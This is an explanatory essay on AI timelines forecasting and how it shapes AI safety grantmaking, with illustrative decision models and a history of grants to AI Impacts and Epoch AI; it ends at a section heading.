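# AI timelines research as an input to safety grantmaking

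## What is AI timelines research, and why did safety funders want it?

AI timelines research tries to forecast when artificial intelligence will reach some defined level of ability. Researchers survey experts, extrapolate trends in computing, compare AI with older technologies and model how much computation a very capable system might need. Much of their funding has come from philanthropists who fund AI safety, meaning work to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm through accident or misuse. These funders wanted forecasts because some safety work takes a decade or more to produce results. A donor who expects very capable AI in 2030 may therefore want to fund different projects from one who expects it in 2080.

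An AI timeline, as forecasters use the phrase, is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches the chosen level. The median date is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI has got there. People often quote only the median, which throws away most of the forecast. Here are two invented forecasts, both made at the start of 2020:

| Chance of arrival by | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2100 |
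|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 37% | 50% | 58% | 75% |

Forecasters A and B would both answer 2050 if asked for a single date, but A puts the chance of AI arriving within ten years at 1%, and B puts it at 20%. All else being equal, a grant that helps only if AI arrives before 2030 is worth twenty times as much on B's numbers. B also thinks there is a 25% chance that the milestone will not have been reached by 2100. A might believe they know roughly what remains to be built, while B is very unsure how hard the problem is.

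Half the probability in a timelines forecast lies after the median date, so work finished later can still matter. The essay *Enough about AI timelines* criticizes people who drop projects that would peak around 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, as if such later work counted for nothing.

### Which milestone?

A date means little until the forecaster names the thing that arrives. Three terms recur, and they are not interchangeable.

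High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the usual milestone in expert surveys, though its definition varies. In a 2014 survey, Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an AI system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2015, suggested a tighter definition: a machine that can match the median worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost.

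Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. The most important one here is from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, where AGI means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's own term, and it concerns consequences more than abilities. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He listed three ways a system could qualify. It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that causes such a change. It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or over half of all wages, at roughly human cost. Or it could be a technology, such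 as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that causes the change directly.

A machine that could do 95% of occupations in 2040, but cost 5,000 times as much as the people it would replace, would meet Muehlhauser's definition of HLMI. Its price would make it fail Davidson's definition of AGI and Karnofsky's employment test. If running costs fell tenfold every five years, closing the gap would take more than eighteen years. Conversely, a system that did brilliant science and nothing else could transform the world while failing every definition of HLMI. Karnofsky thought that transformative AI would mostly be the easier milestone to reach. That seems right for the loose survey wording, but the cost clause shows that the order can reverse. Forecasters have often been vaguer than this. Muehlhauser complained that they rarely said precisely what they were forecasting, so nobody could be sure how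 to combine their forecasts.

Readers also tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative" implies. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, partly because of widespread talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually means something much smaller. Its note charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. Open Philanthropy added that the full effect of transformative AI need not appear by the forecast date. Developments in AI might make it more or less inevitable by then, much as the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been settled by 1810, before most of it had happened.

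### Who paid and who forecast

Open Philanthropy is the main funder in this history. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own and relies on Open Philanthropy to find and recommend grants, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but nearly everything described here happened under the old name. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* that it probably had the majority of the money in AI safety, which would make its beliefs about AI timelines matter more than anyone else's.

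Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other large donor. Fortune (2020) described Tallinn as a prominent supporter of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, two of the oldest groups working on AI risk. Tallinn now gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises donations but makes no grants itself. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, its evaluators estimate the value of each extra dollar to each applicant, and Tallinn specifies how much to defer to each evaluator.

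According to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014. The organization collects evidence about when human-level AI will arrive and what will follow, and it runs the best-known surveys of machine learning researchers. It names philanthropists who fund AI research among its intended readers.

Epoch AI started in April 2022 to forecast transformative AI and track trends in machine learning. Its early funding included a grant from Open Philanthropy, according to its *2022 impact report*. The Forecasting Research Institute grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting tournaments. It asks the same questions of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range predictions.

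### What a funder could know in 2015 and 2016

When Open Philanthropy first looked into AI risk, the field was tiny. Its 2015 report noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each spent about $1 million a year, and that Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. Open Philanthropy turned to Muehlhauser, who had previously run MIRI, on the question of AI timelines. He had followed the few people working on the question since 2011, so he did no literature search. He relied heavily on material that Grace and Christiano had already gathered at AI Impacts.

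The surveys were poor. Most of them polled people who were not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or happened to be at a particular conference. Muehlhauser found only one that avoided all three problems, Müller and Bostrom's poll of the 100 most-cited living AI researchers, whose median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050. Karnofsky thought even this one was weak, because the respondents were probably answering off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. Karnofsky also could not tell whether the estimates were likely to be too early or too late. People who agree to answer such questions may be unusually keen on the technology, which would make their dates too early, but they may also have projected past progress forward without allowing for the money and researchers then entering the field, which would make their dates too late.

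Published forecasts by individuals were no more reassuring. About 70% of them came from three groups: the first generation of AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser noticed in Grace's chart of all the predictions that the median predicted date seemed to get later by about a year every year. One explanation is that people with no idea when a technology will arrive say "10 to 50 years", because less than 10 seems too soon without a clear path and more than 50 feels overconfident.

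The second kind of evidence was a comparison of computers with brains. Forecasters estimate how much computation a human brain does, then extrapolate the price of computing to the year when that much becomes affordable. The answers varied widely, partly because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude. Under a method associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, computing power equal to a brain's was already available for about $3 an hour. Other assumptions gave dates from 2027 to 2055 for a machine that could compete with a worker paid $100 an hour, and another estimate ran from 2042 to 2087. Most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to also thought software would be the bottleneck, and every adjustment for its difficulty looked like a guess. Some of the dates were close to those from the surveys, but this agreement counted for less because experts had known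 of Moravec's extrapolations for years and may have borrowed from them.

Karnofsky instead relied mostly on private conversations, mainly with three friends who were early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others listed "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that humans could do but no AI system yet could. The list did not look especially long, several items might share a solution, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and said that a longer or more varied list could have made the estimate much lower.

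This was a reasonable way to form a view, but nobody outside the conversations could check it. Karnofsky acknowledged this, writing that it was not realistic to aim to convince readers when so much rested on undocumented conversations. The advisers were also friends and not a representative sample of researchers.

Muehlhauser summarized what anyone knew about HLMI timelines as "Very little", and gave a 70% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 120 years. His review also noted that he could sometimes persuade other forecasters that they were wrong about one input, such as the lesson of past failed predictions, but this rarely changed their final date. Their forecasts may not have been based on their stated reasons at all. A written model that listed each input would at least make that visible.

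### Worldview investigations

In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a new function at Open Philanthropy called "worldview investigations". Staff would identify debatable beliefs that strongly affected which causes the organisation funded, examine the case for and against each, and write up the arguments for outsiders to criticise. Karnofsky's only example was the belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. Changing the organisation's views would count as a major benefit.

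The research went slowly because the questions crossed several academic fields and belonged to none, so an analyst had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in any. The team began with a range of questions about AI risk. A year later, Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the team had narrowed its focus to one question, whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades. Three drafts were well advanced by then. In a comment on the online post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, someone who had observed the team recalled that an investigation generally took over a year, with a long round of expert review before publication.

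The organisation expected to divide its money between "near-termist" giving, such as global health, and "long-termist" giving, which aims at the long-run future and includes AI safety. Karnofsky called the worldview investigations crucial both for deciding how to split this money and for choosing among long-termist causes. His next review, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, listed finished reports by Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Davidson.

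### The main works, and the dispute over them

- May 2016: Karnofsky defines transformative AI and gives a first public estimate of when it might come.
- May 2017: Grace and colleagues release a large survey of machine learning researchers. AI Impacts runs further rounds in 2022 and 2023.
- September 2020: Cotra puts out a draft report that estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI from biological comparisons. Carlsmith's report on the brain's computation appears the same year.
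- March 2021: Davidson publishes the semi-informative priors report, which forecasts AGI from how long the field has tried and how comparable fields have fared. A report on AI and explosive economic growth follows in June.
- August 2022: Cotra moves to an earlier median date.
- September 2022 to May 2023: Open Philanthropy takes entries for a contest, described in the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* entry, for essays that might change its views on AI timelines and risk.
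- 2023: Davidson publishes a model of how fast AI would go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports on a tournament that set superforecasters against experts.
- April 2025: the AI Futures Project, which Tallinn has supported, publishes *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks this research did harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he charges that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it had bad timelines, that these timelines "were in control of funding", and that the group promoted them in public at the expense of saner views. Open Philanthropy said in its introduction to a 2024 collection of its staff's writings on AI that it had no institutional view on the subject and that its staff and grantees often disagreed.

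These positions differ on two questions of fact. The first is how much the forecasts determined which safety work got funded. The second is whether median dates decades away became self-reinforcing, with funders backing people who shared those dates and newcomers adopting the funder's estimate instead of forming their own.

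## How can a forecast of arrival dates change what a funder supports?

An AI timeline can affect whether a funder works on AI risk at all, how fast it spends, which projects it picks given how long they take to produce results, and what kind of world it prepares for. A forecast that settles one of these choices can be no help with another.

A forecast can change how much priority a funder gives AI risk. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that AI risk would probably have remained a focus area even without the estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but would have ranked lower. Cotra gave a rougher threshold in a 2021 interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan. She said Open Philanthropy, and probably many others, cared whether someone could make a convincing case for a probability in the "tens of percent" within 10 to 20 years. If so, AI risk would get more money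 relative to other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-run prospects), and existential risks would get more relative to other causes.

The forecast also affects which kinds of projects a funder should support. If AI may arrive within 20 years, a funder can probably name the institutions that will build it and guess at the methods, so grants can be specific. If nobody could describe a plausible way for AI to arrive within 30 years, Cotra would have favored broad projects that take a generation, such as work with high school students, long efforts to influence political parties and general education in reasoning. Funders would then be trying to reach people whose children might become AI researchers.

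Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives more recent examples in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). The note compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Backing candidates for junior political office makes more sense for the later dates, because candidates need time to rise. Building a safety field in China also makes more sense for those dates, because it is slow work and China is more likely to lead by then. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques look best if automation comes by 2027.

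### A small model

All of these judgments have the same structure. The value of a grant is the sum, over possible arrival dates, of the chance that AI arrives then times how much the grant helps if it does:

value = Σ P(AI arrives at date t) × (benefit of the grant if AI arrives at t)

In an invented example with only two periods, a quick project and a slow one cost the same. The quick project might be a set of safety tests for existing systems, and the slow one might be a new university department.

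| Benefit, in arbitrary units | AI within ten years | AI later |
|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 5 | 1 |
| Slow project | 0 | 2 |

If p is the chance of arrival within ten years, a quick project worth 5 if arrival is early and 1 if it is late has an expected value of 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. A slow project worth nothing if arrival is early and 2 if it is late has an expected value of 2(1 − p), or 2 − 2p. The quick project is therefore worth more whenever p is above 1/6, about 17%. At 10%, the slow project is worth 1.8 and the quick one 1.4. At 20%, the quick project is worth 1.8 and the slow one 1.6, even though late arrival is four times as likely as early arrival.

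This calculation uses the chance of arrival within ten years, not the median date. Forecasters A and B in the previous section both had a median of 2050, but A put that chance at 1% and B put it at 20%, so A should fund the slow project and B the quick one. Two funders with medians of 2045 and 2080 should make the same choice if both put the chance at 10%.

In a 2021 online question session with Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, suggested that moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 might change surprisingly little, because people choose their work mostly for other reasons, such as how tractable a problem is and whether it suits them. Cotra agreed that many careers might not change, but thought that Open Philanthropy's priorities would, and that many people early in their careers should change course. In the example, Cotra is right about the funder, because a median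 only 11 years away normally puts the chance of arrival within ten years not far below one half, well past 1/6. Moving the median from 2070 to 2050, however, might make no difference.

The example assumes that AI arrives eventually. A funder who doubts this can add a third column, "never", in which both projects are worth little. This would usually not change which project is better, but it would affect the priority decision, because both would look worse compared with a grant for, say, malaria nets.

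### What is a better forecast worth?

Suppose the funder could learn for certain whether AI will arrive within ten years. It would then back the quick project if AI will arrive by then and the slow one if it won't. If the chance of early arrival is 10%, this is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 units on average. The best choice without the information is worth 1.8, so the information adds 0.5. At 20%, the figures are 2.6 and 1.8, a gain of 0.8. The gain peaks at about 0.83 when the chance is 1/6, where the two projects have equal expected value. For a funder who starts at 1%, the gain is only 0.05.

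Real forecasts only shift the probability. A funder that starts at 10% might commission a study that will move its estimate to either 4% or 16%, with equal chances. Even the large rise to 16% would leave the slow project ahead, by 1.68 units to 1.64, so the study is worth nothing to this funder. Another study might have a 20% chance of moving the estimate to 30% and an 80% chance of moving it to 5%. At 30% the funder would switch to the quick project and gain 0.8 units, so before its result is known the study is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 units, under a third of the value of perfect foresight.

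A forecast doesn't help a funder decide when no plausible result would change the choice. This can happen because the starting probability is far from the threshold, because the study is too weak to change anyone's estimate much, or because one project is at least as good in every scenario. If the quick project produced 2 units under late arrival instead of 1, it would never do worse than the slow one, and a funder could choose between them without a timeline.

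The value of a forecast also depends on how much money is at stake. If $10 million buys the 1.8 units of the slow project, and benefits rise in proportion to spending, then the 0.16 units gained from the study are worth about $900,000. With $100 million at stake, the same study is worth about $9 million, though it costs no more to produce. This is a decent argument for large funders to pay for forecasts that small ones should ignore. It also means a funder should say beforehand what result would change its plans, as the Future Fund, another large donor, did when it published probability thresholds in 2022.

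The calculation leaves out a forecast's value in persuading people. Cotra told Filan that a good story for arrival within 10 to 20 years was "persuasion relevant" as well as decision relevant, because Open Philanthropy wanted to bring other people into the field. A forecast could help do that even if it didn't change the funder's own grants. But the number of people a forecast recruits doesn't show whether it is a good forecast.

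### How fast to spend

Money that a funder saves this year can earn a return and pay for more work later, unless AGI arrives first. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this trade-off for a single funder that divides its money between safety research, influence over AI developers, and saving. Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model weights the chance of a good outcome at each possible arrival date by the probability that AGI arrives then, and searches for the spending plan that gives the highest total.

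The recommended average spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital per year, was roughly as follows.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimate the AI risk community's actual spending at no more than 3% a year, below every figure here. They also find that a harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is further off. The S-shaped curve is a likely reason, since a funder with little money and a lot of time may do better by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part.

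*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and gets much lower spending rates. In the model, a funder chooses once a decade how much to spend. If the median arrival date is ten years away, the recommended rate is 5% a year in the first decade. If the median is around 2050, the rate peaks at 3%. If the median is a century away, the recommendation is to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

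Both models recommend faster spending if AGI will arrive earlier, but with a median about a decade away, one recommends spending 5% and the other at least 25%. A funder who accepts a forecast could therefore still be unsure of its budget by a factor of five. Part of the gap probably comes from how the models treat money left over after a safe AGI arrives. The simpler model gives that money value, while Cook and Corlouer's model counts only the chance of success. An earlier draft of the simpler model also gave leftover money no value, and it recommended spending a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything.

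Both models also take a full probability distribution as input, with the median as one of its parameters. Both make it too easy to spend money well. The simpler one assumes that a funder can turn any amount of money into research instantly. After one reader objected that the field was short of people more than money, the model was rerun with labor in place of capital. The rerun assumed that the field had 1% of the workers it needed and could grow by 20% a year, with a median arrival date of 2050. The resulting plan put everyone on recruitment and training until 2050 and nobody on direct research. That would be a strange plan for anyone who gave AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and it shows how much the assumed growth rate can affect the result.

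### Should early arrival get extra weight?

Many people in AI safety give early-arrival scenarios more attention than their probability alone would justify, because they think those scenarios are easier to influence. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris both made this point in replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. Shlegeris added that a hypothesis can strongly influence grants even when grantmakers think it is probably false. A funder whose median forecast is more than 30 years away could, without contradicting itself, spend most of its money preparing for AI to arrive sooner.

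*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives the best-developed version of the argument. It compares roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with its arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later"). Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so each doubling of effort might add about the same amount to the chance of solving it. If so, an extra dollar on a problem that will receive $10 million in total does ten times as much good as an extra dollar on one that will receive $100 million. If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on the problem, so each extra dollar does more good.

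The comparison is then a product of three ratios:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (P(soon) ÷ P(later)) × (usefulness of soon work now ÷ usefulness of later work now) × (total effort if later ÷ total effort if soon)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated three factors for comparing the value of work that assumes AI will arrive soon with work that assumes it will arrive later. The first factor was the probability of soon arrival divided by that of later arrival. Its median was 0.22, so respondents typically thought later arrival more than four times as likely. The medians for the other two factors were 1.5 and 10. Multiplying all three medians gives 3.3, which makes work for soon arrival about three times as valuable despite its lower probability. Without the probability ratio, it would be 15 times as valuable.

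Cotton-Barratt then made the opposite assumption about growth, that work done today attracts further work, so a 1% boost to the field now is still a 1% boost decades later. The comparison then depends on how much effort each problem has received so far, and the median estimate was that later-focused work had received three times as much. The answer becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favors later-focused work. The truth is presumably somewhere between the two models, and Cotton-Barratt concluded only that the two kinds of work were of roughly comparable value, with a weak case for shifting toward soon-focused work.

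Even that may be too confident. Only five people estimated most of the ratios. Taking the lowest answer to all three questions in the direct-value model gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one person's numbers for another's could reverse the decision, and saw this as a reason to research the inputs. Several of those inputs, such as how much money will eventually flow into the field, are not AI timelines.

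Funders also risk counting the same advantage twice. In the small model, tripling the benefit of early-arrival work from 5 to 15 would lower the threshold from 1/6 to 1/16, so a funder at 10% would choose the quick project. But the 5 is already meant to be the benefit if AI arrives early. If the funder reached that number by noticing how few people work on early arrival, it already includes the advantage that tripling would add.

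#### The case against

Forethought accepts that scenarios where AI arrives early are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI systems seizing control, but argues that this doesn't settle which scenarios to prioritize, especially for funders. Later arrival gives the field more time to grow and to work out what to do. If the field grew at the 10% to 25% a year that Forethought reports for the effective altruism community, it would be two to six times as large after eight years.

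Averting a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. Two researchers at Forethought each estimated the chances of avoiding other disasters, such as a tiny group holding nearly all power. One rated the future after a 2035 arrival as 29% better than after a 2027 arrival, and the other rated it 54% better. Using the 54% figure and ignoring how likely each date is, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should focus on 2027 only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.5 points.

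Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start immediately may well pass this test. It is less convinced that funders do, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. It recommends that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035. The argument about how quickly money can be spent seems strong, but the numbers are much weaker, and the two researchers wrote that they could have reached a different ranking on a different day.

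Cook and Corlouer found that giving up on early-arrival worlds as hopeless and saving the money was only occasionally a funder's best plan. It was best only if the chance of success was low now but would rise steeply after decades of preparation, the discount rate was low, and influence over AI developers either stayed affordable or did not matter much.

A different objection is that the line between quick and slow projects is too sharp. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that research that is far from finished when capable AI arrives can still be useful, because researchers could direct AI systems to continue it. In the small model, raising the slow project's benefit under early arrival from 0 to 1 moves the threshold from 1/6 to 1/5. This modest change is enough to turn the quick project's advantage at 20% into a tie. The argument looks stronger for written research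 than for a half-built institution, which an AI system could not easily finish in a few months.

If a funder backs quick projects now and plans to turn to slow ones, such as building institutions, in ten years if AI has not arrived, some of the slow projects will be less valuable by then. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, pointed out that some work must happen in sequence, like the stories of a skyscraper, and that a movement which recruits its own recruiters grows more the earlier it starts. Extra money later cannot fully make up for the lost years. Ord was least sure about the need for sequence, since examples from business suggested a lead time of only a couple of years. The case for starting early is therefore stronger for movements and training than for research in general.

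Ord went further, suggesting that specialist research done decades ahead could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because people cannot yet see which problems will matter. He favored movement-building and better strategy for the following decade. But his argument relied on survey medians of 2040 and 2050, which he took to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. It left out the chance that AI would arrive much earlier, leaving no time to do the specialist work later. Cotton-Barratt's report, published the next year, was partly a response to this omission.

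### Can a funder decide well while predicting badly?

In a reply under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Karnofsky compared a grantmaker to a stock trader, who needs to know whether to buy or sell and how to hedge, but doesn't need a careful probability for every future price. Some actions work well across many scenarios, while others work only if a particular prediction is right. Karnofsky described spending a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years.

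The small model can show when this claim about robust choices holds. We can add a third project, worth 3 units if AI arrives early and 1.7 if it arrives late. Its expected value is 1.83 at a 10% chance of early arrival, just ahead of the slow project, and 1.96 at 20%, ahead of the quick one. It is the best choice anywhere between about 9% and 26%, so a funder could be wrong by a factor of almost three and still choose correctly, and a better forecast within that range would not change the choice.

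But a project like this may not exist. A funder can always split the money equally between the quick and slow projects, but that gives 1.6 units at 10% and 1.7 at 20%, second best both times. Splitting limits the damage from a mistake without removing it, though it can be the best option if each project has diminishing returns. Shah made a similar concession in the same discussion, saying that people should look for actions that do not depend on the timeline, but that this sometimes gives up a lot of value, and then they should use the best information they have.

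Karnofsky also thought that a chance of AGI by 2036 anywhere from 10% to 50% was reason enough to act urgently. That seems right for deciding whether AI risk deserved serious money, since even 10% was high by most people's standards at the time. But the range is very wide for choosing projects. At 10% the third project beats the quick one by 1.83 to 1.4, while at 50% the quick one wins by 3 to 2.35.

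A funder with an accurate forecast can still choose badly, because the benefits in the table are also estimates. Suppose a funder correctly puts the chance of early arrival at 20% but estimates the slow project's benefit under late arrival at 3 units when it is actually 2. It will choose the slow project over the quick one and lose 0.2 units. Karnofsky gives a real example. Many people with the shortest timelines wanted Open Philanthropy to put more into alignment research and less into policy, and he thinks following their advice would often have made its grants worse.

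Yudkowsky's reply to Shlegeris challenges the separation. He argued that if grantmakers tell researchers that AI is probably many years off and unlikely to kill everyone, but ask for some papers just in case, the papers they get will tend to do more harm than good. If he is right, a funder's beliefs affect both which grants it picks and how much they help. A hedge against early arrival may then be worth less than 5 units because its funders do not expect to need it.

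## Who paid for timelines research, how much, and what did they get?

Most of the grant money for AI timelines research went to two nonprofits. AI Impacts received about $3.5 million between 2016 and late 2026, and Epoch AI received about $50 million from 2022 onward. Open Philanthropy, under its old and new names, supplied 43% of AI Impacts' total and 96% of Epoch AI's. Tournaments, prediction platforms and other general forecasting work received tens of millions more. These totals exclude Open Philanthropy's own reports on AI timelines because its staff wrote them.

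### AI Impacts

Open Philanthropy made six grants to AI Impacts:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | $32,000 | General support |
| June 2018 | $100,000 over two years | General support |
| November 2020 | $50,000 | General support |
| June 2022 | $364,893 | General support |
| August 2023 | $345,000 | Survey of AI experts |
| 2023 | $620,000 over two years | General support |

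These grants total $1,511,893 on Open Philanthropy's own list, and 88% of the money arrived in 2022 or later. Over the first five and a half years they averaged about $33,000 a year, too little to pay one full-time researcher.

The published reasons are brief. Open Philanthropy described the 2018 grant, which Daniel Dewey investigated, as a discretionary renewal to support work on "strategic questions" about the risks of advanced AI. It gave the same reason in 2016 and again in 2020, when Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra were the investigators. *AI Impacts — General Support*, the notice of the 2022 grant, names no investigator, and neither do the notices of the 2016 and survey grants.

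Davidson and Cotra were well placed to judge the work, since Cotra had released the draft biological anchors report two months earlier and Davidson's semi-informative priors report came out four months later. But none of these notices explained what Open Philanthropy might do differently depending on what AI Impacts found. That is normal for a $50,000 grant but a bit thin for $364,893, because a forecast's value depends so much on whether it can change a decision.

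The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant table lists another $1.67 million in grants to AI Impacts: $70,000 in 2019, $60,000 in 2020, $303,000 in 2021, $546,000 in 2022, $341,000 in 2023 and $351,000 in 2026. Jaan Tallinn provided about $1.17 million of this, counting the 2019 grant, which came from a pool of money that his donations had originally funded. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave $102,000 and the Future of Life Institute gave $162,000. The remaining $239,000 came in 2026 from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for Good Ventures' grants, so it shouldn't count as an independent donor's judgment.

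By July 2022 AI Impacts had also received $250,000 from the Future Fund and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum. The known total is about $3.5 million, or roughly $350,000 a year. The true figure is somewhat higher, because before the 2023 grant AI Impacts already listed the Future of Life Institute as a past supporter, along with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a company called Fathom Computing.

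#### What the money produced

AI Impacts organizes its research as web pages, each on one question or body of evidence. Its researchers gather what is known, suggest a reasonable interpretation, record the disagreements and revise the page as new objections come in. Besides AI timelines, AI Impacts set out to study how much warning people would get before AI became disruptive, what human-level AI would do to the economy, and whether such systems would tend to pursue particular goals.

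Katja Grace led rounds of the expert survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round. Good Ventures dates the survey grant to August 2023, a few months before that paper, in *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. If the full $345,000 went to the 2023 round, each respondent cost about $124. That figure may be too high, since Open Philanthropy revised the amount in March 2024 and some of the money could have paid for the next round. A peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) followed in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The results of the 2024 round had not come out by the end of October 2025.

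The other output covers more than timelines. The AI Impacts blog includes a long argument for slowing AI down, a list of ten arguments that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and an informal test of how 500 people reacted to such arguments. Jeffrey Heninger wrote a history of how American environmentalism became partisan, with advice for other movements. In 2024 AI Impacts ran an essay competition, with $25,000 in prizes, on using AI to automate wisdom and philosophy. Very little of this would help anyone estimate when advanced AI will arrive, though a funder of AI safety might reasonably want it anyway.

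By late 2026 AI Impacts had become very small. It lists Grace as its only researcher, with two support staff and 18 past contributors, including Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. The group works from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* describes it as an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship with restricted funding, so MIRI handles its legal and financial administration but can't spend its money on MIRI's own projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not recommend a grant to AI Impacts in 2024 or 2025, and the group published nothing on its blog between December 2024 and October 2025. The $351,000 it received in 2026 would fund a group this size for about a year.

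### Epoch AI

Epoch AI went the other way. The donor list on Epoch AI's *Funders* page shows nine grants from Coefficient Giving, counting those it made as Open Philanthropy:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
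| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improving a mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centers |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The total is $47.8 million. Of this, $26.1 million came in 2026, more than in the previous four years combined. Tallinn gave a further $600,000 directly, and the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $646,000.

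The second-smallest grant reveals the most about what the funder wanted. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy paid Epoch $188,558 to support worldview investigations related to AI, giving a grantee part of a job it had previously done in-house.

Most of Epoch's work is measurement. Epoch AI (2026) reported that in 2025 it spent $5 million, employed 21 people full-time and published over a hundred pieces of work. It used satellite images and building permits to track new data centers, combined dozens of benchmarks into a single index of AI ability, and released an economic model of automation. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's report *AI in 2030*, which extended current trends in computing power and data to the end of the decade. Epoch published several times as many short data notes and newsletters in 2025 as in the year before, but 30% fewer full reports and papers.

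Coefficient Giving uses this material to think about AI timelines. Luke Muehlhauser, who now runs its AI governance and policy work, told Epoch that AI timelines were "a key crux" for its AI grantmaking strategy, and that Epoch's reports often supplied the numbers for an updated analysis. Epoch published this as a testimonial while raising money, so it had reason to choose favorable comments, but Muehlhauser was describing decisions he helps make.

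Coefficient Giving and Epoch are not very independent of each other. Coefficient provides nearly all of Epoch's listed donations, and in January 2026 Davidson and Cotra held two of the four seats on Epoch's board. If a Coefficient analysis and an Epoch report agree about when AI will arrive, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with different funders, advisers and data.

### Tournaments and the Forecasting program

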